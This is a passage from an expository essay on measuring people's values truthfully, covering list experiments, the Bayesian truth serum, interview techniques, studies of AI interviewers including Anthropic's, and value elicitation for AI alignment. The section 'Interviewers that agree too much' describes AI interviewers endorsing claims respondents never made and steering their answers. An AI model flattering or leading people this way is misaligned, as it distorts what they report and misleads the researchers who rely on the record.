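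A list experiment about nurses' values would need a similar check. The researcher could add a statement that nobody has reason to lie about, such as "I prefer night shifts," and see whether the list and the direct question give similar estimates of how many nurses agree with it.

### How large is the bias?

Blair and colleagues collected list experiments from three decades and compared the results with answers to direct questions. They analysed 264 experiments in which researchers had expected people to misreport. In the table, a plus sign means more people claimed the opinion or behaviour when asked directly than the list experiment implied, and a minus sign means fewer did.

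| Topic | Experiments | Average gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting an authoritarian regime | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 |
| Criticising an authoritarian regime | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Having voted | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |

Blair and colleagues conclude that the bias is typically below 10 points, and were surprised to find almost none for prejudice. They explain the pattern with a theory close to Stocké's. People distort an answer only if they have someone in mind who might learn it, who prefers a particular answer and who could make them suffer for giving another. That someone may be the respondent, or may be as distant as a government, which under a dictatorship can imprison people for their answers.

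But an average near zero doesn't show that people are honest about prejudice. Blair and colleagues note that people in some circles hide racist views and people in others flaunt them. Stocké found opposite biases of this kind that largely cancelled out.

Averages can also hide differences between questions on one topic. In a Kenyan survey that Blair and colleagues reanalysed, the direct question and the list gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a politician. But the list gave a higher estimate of how many had voted for someone because of the money. People evidently found it easier to admit taking the money than to admit that it had decided their vote.

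Artificial deflation may also have distorted the review. Across all topics, the average gap was 12 points for things that people were expected to exaggerate and about 4 points for things they were expected to hide. If every list undercounted by 4 points, a true bias of 8 points in each direction would produce these figures. Differences between the topics could also explain them, and 160 of the 166 experiments that the reviewers could check passed a statistical test for faulty lists. But Frye and colleagues' experience suggests that researchers should run a placebo test too.

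Even a sound list experiment is very imprecise. With 2,000 respondents, Blair and colleagues calculate a standard error of 1.1 points for a typical direct question and 4.1 for a list experiment. The list's variance is therefore about 14 times as large, and it would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise as the direct question. With 1,000 respondents, according to the article's *Errata*, the list comes closer to the truth only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points. By this standard, 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that asking directly would probably have given a better answer.

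Comparing groups is even harder. A list experiment with 2,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between nurses and doctors only if the true difference is more than 20 percentage points. Showing everyone two lists, with the sensitive item on only one, roughly halves the variance, but the study still requires far more people than most interview projects include.

Like the cards, a list hides the nurse's answer from other people but not from herself, so it doesn't reduce self-deception. Blair and colleagues also assume that each respondent has one true answer to conceal. Someone who has never compared loyalty with honesty has no such answer, and her count will reflect whatever she decides on the spot.

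### Paying for honesty

If the nurse shades her answer because it benefits her, the researcher can try to make honesty more rewarding. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT published a method that scores answers without any record to check them against, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. The serum rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

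score = ln(actual share giving the answer / typical predicted share)

The typical prediction is a geometric mean, and a further part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

This favours honesty because people reasonably treat their own view as slight evidence about other people's. Suppose that nurses must choose between loyalty to colleagues and honesty with patients, and that they all start out thinking it equally likely that 60% or 20% of nurses put loyalty first. A nurse is more likely to put loyalty first if the figure is 60%, so by Bayes' rule, one who does raises the probability of 60% from a half to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%, and predicts that 50% of nurses will choose loyalty. A nurse who puts honesty first lowers the probability to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 33%, and predicts that 33% of nurses will choose loyalty.

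If the true figure is 60%, the typical prediction for loyalty is about 42.5%, so the score for loyalty is ln(0.60/0.425) = 0.34. The same formula gives the other scores.

| Share who really put loyalty first | Score for answering "loyalty" | Score for answering "honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | +0.24 |

The nurses don't know which row is true, so each nurse weights the rows by how likely he or she thinks they are. The nurse who values loyalty expects 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59 = 0.11 for saying "loyalty" and −0.19 for saying "honesty". The nurse who values honesty expects −0.28 for saying "loyalty" and 0.05 for saying "honesty". Each does best by telling the truth if the others do too.

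The method suits groups whose members misjudge one another. Suppose all ten nurses on the ward privately oppose blame, but each predicts that only one in ten will say so. If they all answer truthfully, each scores ln(1.0/0.1) = 2.3, because the opinion is more common than they predicted.

But the serum assumes that people know their own views. It rewards them for reporting what they believe about themselves, so a nurse who wrongly thinks she puts honesty first expects to earn most by repeating her mistake. A nurse with no settled view has nothing to report truthfully, and payment may only encourage her to guess what will score well. The method also requires many respondents who start from similar assumptions and trust a formula that few of them will understand. And a few pounds won't persuade a nurse to risk her job, so researchers would have to combine the payment with anonymity.

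An older method, known as the "bogus pipeline", is to convince people that a lie would be detected. Einarsen and Våland describe studies of drug use in which researchers let participants believe that a blood test would check their answers. The method relies on deception, and few nurses would believe that a blood test could measure their honesty.

### Spotting and discouraging tailored answers

*Everything Is Perfect, and We Have No Problems* (Bergen and Labonté, 2020) describes how a team in rural Ethiopia tried to develop methods that interviewers can use while still holding a conversation. Nine interviewers held 24 individual interviews and 12 group discussions about the health of mothers and babies. The government wanted all women to give birth in health facilities, and one group insisted that no woman in their community ever gave birth at home.

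The interviewers met after each day's work to discuss answers that seemed tailored. They became suspicious when people denied problems that everyone knew about, gave vague answers, or praised the government at length. Some people looked nervous or glanced at others for approval. One participant suddenly used technical terms for the stages of antenatal care, and the interviewer suspected that a local health worker had coached her. Local health workers had recruited the participants, often from people with political connections, so part of the problem arose during recruitment.

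Nervousness and self-contradiction are weak evidence that someone is tailoring their answers. Bergen and Labonté point out that people may be nervous because they are talking to a stranger, and may contradict themselves because their views are complicated. The interviewers were confident that they could detect tailoring but couldn't fully explain how, and nobody tested whether they were right. Suppose that 20 of 100 nurses tailor their answers, and that an interviewer correctly suspects 14 of them but also suspects 24 of the 80 honest ones. Most of the 38 suspects would have told the truth. It therefore makes sense to respond to a cue by asking another question rather than discarding the answer.

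The team also changed how it asked questions. The table shows some of its techniques, with a version for the nurse.

| Technique | In Ethiopia | With the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Admit that people differ | "Some women attend antenatal visits and others don't. Why?" | "Some nurses report every error and others don't. Why?" |
| Ask indirectly | Ask which harmful practices existed in the past, and whether any might continue | Ask what used to happen after an error, and whether it still does |
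| Ask for a story | Ask about a time when the person experienced the problem | Ask about the last error on her shift |
| Repeat assurances | Remind people of confidentiality before sensitive questions | Say again who will and won't see the transcript |

These techniques require little besides time and training, but the evidence for them is weak because the team didn't compare interviews with and without them. Acknowledging that people differ could also bias answers in the opposite direction if the nurse concludes that the interviewer expects a confession.

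Rapport can also increase misreporting. The Ethiopian interviewers used humour and talked about themselves to put people at ease, but Bergen and Labonté cite a Vietnamese study in which familiarity with the interviewer led people to report fewer risky behaviours. The Ethiopian interviewers were at first reluctant to say that participants might be shading their answers, since this could reflect badly on their own skills. Bergen and Labonté advise senior researchers to make the subject easier to raise, for instance by describing cases from their own work.

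### Past choices and other people

Asking about specific events produced the clearest result in Ethiopia. Some participants said that home births never happened, but when interviewers later asked where their own children had been born, most of them said at home. They may not have seen the second question as a test of the first, and it is also easier to repeat an official principle than to make up a story about a birth.

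For the nurse, the equivalent question is "What did you do after the last error you noticed?" This can help with two of the three failures. If she is concealing something, she has to make up details that fit together. If she is mistaken about herself, remembering three errors she kept quiet about may correct her view of how much honesty matters to her. The question helps less if she has no settled view, although an earlier choice at least shows what she did when something was at stake. But a specific admission is more dangerous than a general one, so a frightened nurse may say less.

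Third-person questions are safer for the nurse to answer. The interviewer asks what "most nurses" would do, hoping that she will attribute her own view to them. Bergen and Labonté cite a 1993 experiment by Robert Fisher in which direct and indirect questions produced different average answers on socially sensitive matters but not on neutral ones. That fits the idea that people shade their answers less when asked indirectly. But the nurse may instead say what she thinks other nurses would do. On the ward where everyone privately opposes blame, each nurse believes that her colleagues support it. If the interviewer asks what most of them think, she will sincerely say that they support blame, and he will record the false consensus instead of the nurses' private views.

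### Asking again and checking elsewhere

Repeat interviews are the best way to find out whether a value is settled. In the model of error, noise changes from one occasion to the next, but the held value and any constant bias stay the same. Suppose nurses' scores for honesty have a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from lasting differences between nurses and 1 from noise. Their scores in two interviews will then correlate at 3/4 = 0.75. If the correlation is only 0.2, most of the differences between nurses in the first interview came from noise, and so would most of the differences in a report that ranks them by honesty.

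A high correlation between people's answers in two interviews doesn't show that the answers are true, because a constant bias doesn't change the correlation. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. A longer interval between the interviews reduces this problem but gives them more time to change their minds, and more of them will drop out.

Comparing interviews with other sources can reveal a bias that repetition misses. The Ethiopian interviewers could recognise a false claim about home births because they already knew such births happened. On a hospital ward, a researcher could compare the nurses' stories with the error log or with what colleagues remember. This threatens the nurses' privacy, because a researcher who can match an interview with a log can identify the speaker. The comparison also tests only the facts in a story, and a nurse can report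 an error accurately while misdescribing why she reported it.

Even accurate records can show only that people misreported, not why. In 1952, 74% of respondents in an American election study said that they had voted, although official turnout was 63%. Some may have wanted to look like good citizens, while others may have confused one election with another. Blair and colleagues argue that people's wish to hide that they didn't vote explains at most a small part of such overreporting. That claim seems too strong, because their own estimate for that part is 7 percentage points, which would be more than half of the 1952 gap. The interval around their estimate runs from −1 to 14 points, so their data can't show which cause matters more.

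### From groups to individuals

Randomised response and list experiments estimate how common a view is in a group. They can't reveal one nurse's values, because they protect her by preventing anyone from working out her answer. In the example with the cards, a "yes" raises the chance that a nurse puts her colleague first from 30% to 50%. If the researcher asked her to draw ten times, seven yeses would raise the chance to 93%, but she would lose the protection that was meant to make her answer honestly.

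The truth serum, private questionnaires and careful interviews all collect an answer from each person, but none of them measures how far that answer is from the truth. Researchers can estimate the typical error by using a second method on the same population. Suppose that 15% of nurses tell an interviewer that they put colleagues first, and a large randomised-response study estimates the true figure at 30%. If nobody falsely claims to put colleagues first, then 15 of every 85 nurses who told the interviewer that patients come first were concealing their view. The researchers can correct the figure for the group, but for any single nurse who says that patients come first, they know only that there is an 18% chance she is concealing her view. Adjusting every nurse's answer to allow for that chance would penalise the truthful nurses too, which is the same mistake as correcting values with desirability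 scores.

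## Are people more truthful with an AI interviewer?

When the nurse fills in a private questionnaire, she doesn't have to worry about an interviewer's disapproval, but nobody can ask her what she means by "honesty". An AI interviewer is a language model that asks the questions and chooses the follow-up questions, so it might give her privacy and still ask what she means. It could also interview thousands of nurses in the time a person needs to interview twenty. Most studies of AI interviewers have tested whether they collect enough usable text and whether people like them, but not whether people tell them the truth.

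### How an AI interviewer works

*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source interviewing system. The researcher first writes a guide containing the topic, the main questions in a fixed order and some sample probes. A main question might be "Tell me about the last error you noticed on a shift." Several "agents", which are language models with different instructions, then run the interview.

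1. A classification agent reads the transcript so far and decides whether the nurse has already covered the question. If she hasn't, the system can ask it exactly as the researcher wrote it. If she has, a reformulating agent can change it to "You mentioned a dosing error. Can you tell me more about it?"
2. The nurse answers that she was scared but wanted to be honest with the family.
3. A classification agent checks whether she is refusing to answer. If she isn't, a probing agent writes a follow-up based on her words and the guide, such as "What were you scared of?"
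4. After each probe, a classification agent decides whether she has said enough. The system then either probes again or moves on.

The fixed questions make the interviews comparable, while the probes let the nurse explain herself. Other systems put the guide and the rules of good interviewing into one long instruction and let the model decide when to probe.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses Claude before and after the interview. According to Anthropic, Claude drafts the interview guide and researchers revise it. Claude then conducts the interviews and searches the transcripts for themes and quotations, which researchers check. The risks of using language models to code transcripts therefore add to any problems with the interview itself.

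### Why people might tell a machine more

According to Stocké, people distort their answers only if they care about approval. A nurse who doesn't seek approval from a computer program has less reason to hide an error from it. Gale Lucas and colleagues tested this idea in 2014 with an animated on-screen interviewer. They led some participants to believe that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to do so.

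People may disclose more without answering more accurately. The best evidence on accuracy is still the experiment by Kreuter and colleagues, in which university records showed that graduates answered more truthfully on the web than to a live interviewer. But a web questionnaire isn't a conversation, and conversation may make people care about approval again. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a 2025 review by Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, describes a 2022 study by Rhim and colleagues in which more conversational chatbots led people to disclose more about themselves but also slightly increased social desirability bias. Most of the review team work for a company that builds AI interviewers, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this drawback.

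People can disclose more to an interviewer and also give more biased accounts. For example, a nurse who would report one error on a form might tell a friendly chatbot about three, and exaggerate her bravery in all three stories.

A small study suggests that people who feel less judged may also feel less obliged to explain their answers. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 15 university students talked to a voice bot about their use of AI, then told a researcher over Zoom what it had been like. Five said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. One student who spoke English as a second language liked that the bot never seemed confused, as human listeners sometimes do. But some felt less need to explain themselves, and one reported that they "didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into every answer.

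These are the students' own impressions. They had no human-led interview on the same topic to compare with, and they gave their opinions to a researcher who had helped build the bot. Even if they were right, talking to a machine helps only with things they would otherwise have concealed, as is true of other forms of privacy.

### A randomised comparison with human interviewers

In *Can AI interview?* (October 2026), Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues report what they call the first direct comparison of data quality in AI-led and human-led interviews. They randomly assigned university students to chat with either an AI interviewer or one of two trained but non-expert human interviewers. The students typed their answers in a room next to the interviewers' and knew whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human and AI interviewers used the same chat window and the same guide, which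 asked about a time the student had received help with their studies and a time they had needed help but hadn't asked for it.

The AI interviewer ran on a small open-weight language model with about 7 billion parameters, which the researchers hosted on their own server. On the first day it repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview. The researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. This left 41 interviews, 20 with the AI and 21 with a person.

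| Measure | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.3 minutes | 28.9 minutes |
| Questions answered | 14 | 31 |
| Characters per answer | 150 | 112 |
| Characters per interview | 1,968 | 3,244 |
| Time to produce the next question | 39 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Students who skipped a question | 0 of 21 | 5 of 20 |

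The AI interviewer collected about 65% more text than human interviewers because it asked more than twice as many questions. The answers were about a quarter shorter, although that difference could be due to chance. Much of the AI's advantage came from replying faster. Students with a human interviewer spent about nine minutes of a 28-minute chat waiting for 14 questions, at 39 seconds each. A person can reply at once in a spoken interview, so much of this advantage might disappear there. The interview guide also capped the number of questions at 44, and seven of the 20 AI interviews reached that limit.

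Two coders rated a sample of answers for specificity, meaning how concrete and detailed they were. Guven and colleagues detected no difference between the two groups, but they had too few students to conclude that there was none. Their interval for the difference runs from 0.71 points in favour of the human interviewers to 0.36 in favour of the AI. When they left out the first day, it ran from 0.94 in favour of the humans to 0.21 in favour of the AI. The coders' agreement was also only moderate, slightly below the conventional minimum for even tentative conclusions. Answers given to the AI may therefore have been as specific as those given to the humans, or noticeably vaguer. The result for relevance is much clearer, because almost every answer in both groups was on topic.

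None of these measures shows whether the students told the truth. A student who claims to have emailed a professor can describe the email in detail even if she never sent it, and thirty follow-up questions may only lead her to invent more. Guven and colleagues warn that length may reflect wordiness as much as depth.

Counting skipped questions can be a misleading way to judge an interviewer. All 22 skips came from students talking to the AI, and Guven and colleagues consider this the clearest way in which it did worse. They suggest that refusing a machine may be less awkward, that students may have treated the chat as a survey, or that the later probes may have felt repetitive. If refusing is less awkward, the skips might even make the data more truthful. Suppose that 40 of 100 nurses have hidden an error. With a human interviewer, 20 of them admit it and 20 deny it. With the AI, 20 admit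 it, 10 deny it and 10 skip the question. The AI then hears half as many lies, even though more answers are missing.

A test of truthfulness would need answers that researchers can check. They could repeat the experiment by Kreuter and colleagues with an AI interviewer, a human interviewer and a plain web form, and compare the answers from all three with the university's records. This wouldn't directly test whether people are truthful about their values, but it would show whether they lie less to an AI interviewer than to a person or a form.

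### Probes, breakdowns and voices

The AI interviewer in Guven and colleagues' trial probed relentlessly, but Zhang and colleagues' voice bot hardly probed at all. Of the bot's 428 turns, only 21 (4.9%) were requests for an example or more detail about something the student had said, while 27.1% were acknowledgements such as "wow, that's interesting". Students found these acknowledgements hollow, but they felt listened to when the bot paraphrased what they had said. The number of probes evidently depends on how researchers set up the system, so neither result describes AI interviewers in general.

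The bot also did not always follow the researchers' instruction to ask one question at a time. Of its turns that contained a question, 28.7% contained at least two, and students often answered the first and forgot the rest. The bot sometimes interrupted students or paused so long that they wondered whether it was still working, and it once ended an interview while the student was still talking. These faults lose information, and some could also distort it. If a bot asks the nurse, "What were you scared of, and did you tell the family everything?", she can avoid the harder question without lying by answering only the easier one.

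Speaking and typing produce different data too. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview Germans about migration, a topic on which people may well hide their opinions. They randomly assigned 1,039 people to a spoken interview, a typed one or a choice between the two. Spoken interviews yielded 609 words on average and typed ones 300, but typed answers had longer sentences and seemed to take more effort. Typed answers grew steadily shorter after about ten exchanges.

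But more people dropped out when they had to speak, and most of those who could choose preferred to type. Only 571 of the 1,039 remained in the analysis, partly because the researchers couldn't match about a quarter of the interviews to the surveys. People who finished rated the AI as polite, clear and impartial, and most said it captured their views much better than a standard questionnaire. Many would still prefer the questionnaire next time.

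People felt understood, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that the record was accurate. Hall's participants accepted some records of their moral opinions that were the opposite of what they had answered. Wuttke and colleagues cite better evidence from Chopra and Haaland, who found that data from AI interviews predicted what people did six months later. That suggests the answers contained real information, though not that people were more honest than they would have been with a human interviewer.

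All three trials used models that were far behind the best ones by the time the results appeared. Newer models may follow instructions better, but an upgrade can also make an interviewer worse. When Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 with instructions they had written for GPT-4o, it lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to the older model.

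### Anthropic's interviews

Anthropic has used AI interviewers on a much larger scale. For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025), published in December 2025, Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each about how they used AI at work and how they felt about it. Anthropic recruited 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists through crowdworking platforms, where people sign up for small paid tasks.

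Some participants told the AI interviewer things they kept from colleagues. A fact-checker said that when a colleague declared that they hated AI, "I just said nothing." All 125 creatives wanted to stay in control of their work, but one musician added, "I hate to admit it, but the plugin has most of the control." By Fjær's reasoning, such unflattering remarks are more credible than flattering ones. But a musician may find it much less embarrassing to admit this to an AI than to another musician, and there were no human interviewers for comparison.

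Anthropic lists several limitations. Crowdworkers may be more experienced with AI or more positive about it than other workers, and most of the sample was Western. Participants knew that an AI was asking them about AI, which may have changed what they said. Claude couldn't see faces or hear voices, and other researchers might have interpreted the transcripts differently. The interviews took place at only one point in time and couldn't show whether AI had caused the improvements people reported.

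Another source of bias is that Anthropic included its hypotheses about each group in the instructions Claude used to draft the interview plan. Human researchers reviewed the plan, but they worked for the same company and presumably knew the hypotheses too. The questions could have steered people towards the answers the researchers expected, much as Stuart Rice's interviewers tended to find the causes of poverty they already believed in.

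The second study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), was far larger. Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. It asked everyone the same questions and adapted its follow-ups. It then classified each person's main wish for AI into one category, and their worries into as many categories as applied. The most common wish was to do better work (18.8%), and the most common worry was that AI is unreliable (26.7%). Anthropic's staff removed identifying details and checked the quotations before publishing them.

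One probe seems to have made a large difference to people's answers. Many people began by asking for help with productivity, but when Claude asked what this would make possible for them, they talked about their families or free time. Someone who wanted to automate emails, for example, then said they wanted more time at home. The probe may have uncovered a value that people hadn't mentioned at first, but it also implied that there was a deeper reason to find, and few people will say that they want to save time so they can do more work. Anthropic could have tested the probe's effect by leaving it out of a random half of the interviews.

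Some people doubted their own answers. One Japanese student, who worried about losing autonomy to Claude, told it that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion".

### Who was missing from the sample

The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* criticises the second study because its participants were active Claude users, the interview asked about hopes before worries, and the company running the study had made the interviewer. The Decoder's *Claude survey* also calls the sample significantly biased. Anthropic acknowledges the problems with the sample and the question order.

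The large number of interviews doesn't correct the bias from interviewing only AI users. With 80,508 people, the margin of error for a share near 50% is only about 0.35 percentage points, but that covers only chance. In a separate survey of Americans, Anthropic found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about losing jobs to it, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all, a group that a study of users leaves out.

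Anthropic partly answers the concern about the order of the questions. People who mentioned a benefit of AI, such as emotional support, were 1.6 to 3.0 times as likely as others to mention the matching harm, such as dependence, depending on the topic. Anthropic argues that if question order had produced this pattern, it should have been about equally strong for every topic. But the order could easily matter more for some topics than for others, and the argument doesn't show whether starting with hopes made people sound more positive overall.

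Differences between regions are also hard to interpret. About 18% of users in sub-Saharan Africa expressed no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests that early adopters in poorer countries may be especially enthusiastic, and that AI has had less effect on jobs there. People in some cultures may also be more reluctant to criticise a company's product to the product itself, or Claude may recognise worries less reliably in some of the 70 languages. Such differences would be even harder to notice in a follow-up analysis, in which Anthropic used Claude to infer people's occupations and their fear of losing their jobs from passing remarks.

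### What people say about their use of AI

Anthropic could compare the professionals' answers with records of behaviour, though not of the same people. It distinguishes augmentation, in which a person and an AI work on a task together, from automation, in which the AI does the task. In the interviews, 65% of professionals described their use of AI as mainly augmentation and 35% as mainly automation. In an earlier analysis of conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation, and the rest were unclassified.

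Anthropic offers five possible explanations:

- The professionals may differ from the people whose conversations it analysed.
- People may revise Claude's work after the chat ends, so a task that looks automated may not be.
- They may use other companies' AI for different tasks.
- What people report may differ from what they do.
- They may experience their use of AI as more collaborative than the conversations suggest.

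The last two are about misreporting, and social desirability bias could well play a part. In the general sample, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and "I work with it" sounds better than "it does my job". If this is the explanation, talking to a machine didn't remove the bias. People may also misreport sincerely, because they remember the tasks they worked hard on and forget the ones they handed over.

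But a gap this large can arise even if everyone tells the truth, because the interviews measured the share of people and the earlier analysis measured the share of tasks. Suppose 65 of 100 professionals use AI for augmentation in 55% of their tasks, and the other 35 do so in 35% of theirs. Each group truthfully names its more common use, so 65% report augmentation. If everyone does the same number of tasks, augmentation makes up 0.65 × 55% + 0.35 × 35% = 48% of them, very close to the share Anthropic observed.

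To measure misreporting, researchers would have to compare each person's answers with that person's own conversations. Anthropic plans a similar comparison for scientists who receive its grants, checking whether their use of Claude matches the hopes they express in interviews. Knowing this may make the scientists more careful about what they say.

### One interviewer for everybody

When one model conducts every interview under the same instructions, answers can't differ because one nurse had a strict interviewer and another a kind one. This is a great advantage by the formula for lost precision, which measures how much interviewers differ from one another. But the model may still bias all the answers in the same direction.

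Suppose nurses give honesty an average weight of 6.0 out of 10. Four human interviewers each talk to 250 nurses, and an AI interviews another 1,000, whom the researcher also divides into four groups.

| Interviewer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different person for each group | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| The same AI for all groups | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

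The human interviewers' results differ by far more than chance would explain, so the researcher can tell that some interviewers are influencing the answers. The AI's results look much more reliable but are further from the truth. The researcher can't detect this error from the results alone, because nurses who really averaged 6.9 would produce the same numbers. Human interviewers can also share a bias, for instance if they all trained together, but they are less likely to share all of their habits.

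An AI interviewer may not influence everyone equally. It adapts its probes to what people write, so it may encourage fluent writers more than hesitant ones and create false differences between groups. Tirumala and colleagues note that voice systems could even choose a different voice for each caller, which might bring back the effects of using different human interviewers. Guven and colleagues warn that companies can update commercial models without notice, so people interviewed in March may in effect have a different interviewer from those interviewed in May.

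Researchers could test for bias from the interviewer by randomly assigning nurses to different models, or to warmer and cooler versions of one model, and comparing the answers. This would be expensive with human interviewers but costs little with software, and AInterviewer can already assign people to different versions automatically. If the answers differ between interviewers, at least one interviewer is biasing them. If the answers match, they are more trustworthy, but models trained on similar text could still share a bias.

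### Interviewers that agree too much

An agreeable model is likely to influence people by approving of what they say. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a student mentioned that companies might use AI to train new employees. The bot replied that this "could definitely speed up learning processes", a claim the student hadn't made, and then asked about drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between praising someone's effort and endorsing their opinion. An interviewer who says "Thank you, that's a helpful example" encourages the nurse to keep talking, but one who says "You clearly put your patients first" interprets her story for her.

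Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, is a particular risk for methods such as Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot drafts a statement of the person's value.

An advantage of typed interviews with an AI is that the transcript contains everything the interviewer communicated, whereas a transcript would miss a person's nods. Researchers can therefore count the leading probes and see what followed them. They could also have a second model check every question before the first one asks it. Zhang and colleagues suggest such a check, but point out that it would add to the pauses that already bothered their participants.

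### Who will read it?

A nurse who expects her manager to read the transcript has the same reason to lie to an AI interviewer as to a human one, even if the AI doesn't judge her.

Interviewees respond to what they believe about the AI, and their beliefs can be wrong. One of Zhang and colleagues' students felt uneasy that the bot might be monitoring every piece of information. Another thought it was following a script, although it was generating most of what it said. Better explanations could correct such mistakes, but they might not change what people think it means to leave an interview to a machine. One student said that an AI interview suggests a company "didn't have time to sit down". A nurse who feels this way about her hospital may not bother to answer carefully.

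The professionals in Anthropic's first study agreed to let the company publish their transcripts, so they had reason to think of readers other than Claude. Before the second study, Anthropic told users that it would use their responses for research, might publish them without identifying details, and would use the findings to improve its models and services. In a transcript that one participant posted online, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, Claude began by saying that the responses would "help shape how we think about AI in everyday life". It also asked people not to share private matters such as health details, so the study was a poor test of whether people confide in machines.

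These announcements also give people a reason to answer strategically. About 12% of users worried that AI is too restricted, and some of them may have stressed this to get a less cautious Claude. One person among 80,508 has little influence, but complaining also takes little effort.

Guven and colleagues recommend running models on the researchers' own servers so that no outside company receives the interviews. This protects the nurse, but she will speak more freely only if she understands the arrangement and trusts the researchers.

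### Answers that a machine wrote

Online interviewees may also let an AI write their answers. Guven and colleagues held their interviews on campus partly to prevent this, which they call a growing problem in online research. They cite Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and A. J. Alvero (2025) on how this can make people's answers more alike.

Suppose 1,000 nurses take part in an online study, and 200 of them paste the questions into a chatbot and submit its answers. Half of the other 800 put patients' trust above loyalty to colleagues, but 90% of the chatbot's answers do. The study will report that 58% of nurses put trust first (400 + 180 out of 1,000). It will also make nurses look more united than they are. The 200 false interviews would probably be long, specific and relevant, so they would score among the best on the measures researchers use to judge AI interviewers.

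Anthropic doesn't list this risk among the first study's limitations, although it recruited participants through crowdworking platforms, where people can earn more by finishing quickly. Users who volunteered for the second study probably had less reason to cheat, but they all had access to a chatbot.

Spoken interviews make it harder to paste in answers, but they drove away many of Wuttke and colleagues' participants. Interviewing people in a supervised room guards against pasting even better, but the researcher can no longer reach tens of thousands of people in a week.

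## Can values collected in interviews guide AI training?

A study that misrecords what nurses value usually leads to a misleading article, but if an AI developer trains a model on the same answers, the error can affect the advice the model gives to everyone who uses it. Developers normally collect people's judgements in a much simpler form than an interview. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers from a model, but their choices don't show why they preferred that answer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

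### Why alignment researchers need to study people

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want or value. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI described one way to do this, by asking people questions and training systems on the answers. They pointed out that this can fail even if the machine learning works perfectly, because people know too little, reason badly in predictable ways, and may answer differently after more thought.

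Irving and Askell therefore wanted social scientists to test the human part of the process before developers relied on it. Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Language models couldn't argue well enough in 2019, so the two proposed that people play every part. Two experts could debate a question from their own field in front of a layperson, and researchers could see whether the honest expert won. Irving and Askell worried more about mistaken judges than dishonest ones, but the same kind of experiment could show how often people give false answers about their values without being caught.

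In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) coded 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 that claimed to align AI with human values. By their count, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant.

The figure for preferences partly reflects how the team chose the papers. They started from papers that cited four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. The coders also disagreed fairly often. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but the average kappa was only 0.22, far below the usual minimum. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, although only a very large error would turn 79% into a minority.

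### From an interview to a moral graph

Moral Graph Elicitation is a method for collecting values that a developer could train a model on. It comes from Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in the Meaning Alignment Institute paper *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They were dissatisfied with an earlier project in which Anthropic asked the public to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The principles people agreed on included "The AI should be fun" and a demand that the AI always do the right thing. Two people can vote for such a principle and mean quite different things by it.

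Following Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as the reasons for a choice that people care about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open, and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the wish for intimacy reflects a value.

To make a value precise, they list what a person pays attention to when making choices based on it. On this approach, "honesty" is several values. One honest person attends to the weak points in her evidence, another to phrases her listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether her words feel true in her body. Each value gets a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what to attend to. The nurse's card might have the title "Deserved trust" and list "moments when a patient relies on something I haven't checked".

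The method has five steps:

1. A participant chooses a difficult question that someone might ask ChatGPT and says what a good answer should consider.
2. GPT-4 interviews her about it. If she gives a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 can ask what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask about a time when she lived by the value or, if she can't think of one, about someone she admires for living by it.
3. GPT-4 drafts a values card, which she can correct. The system also looks for an existing card with the same meaning and, if it finds one, shows her that card.
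4. GPT-4 writes stories about imaginary people who move from one value to another. The participant reads three of them and decides whether each person became wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else.
5. If most participants who judge a change agree that it made the person wiser, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. Each arrow applies to a particular context, such as "When advising someone in distress".

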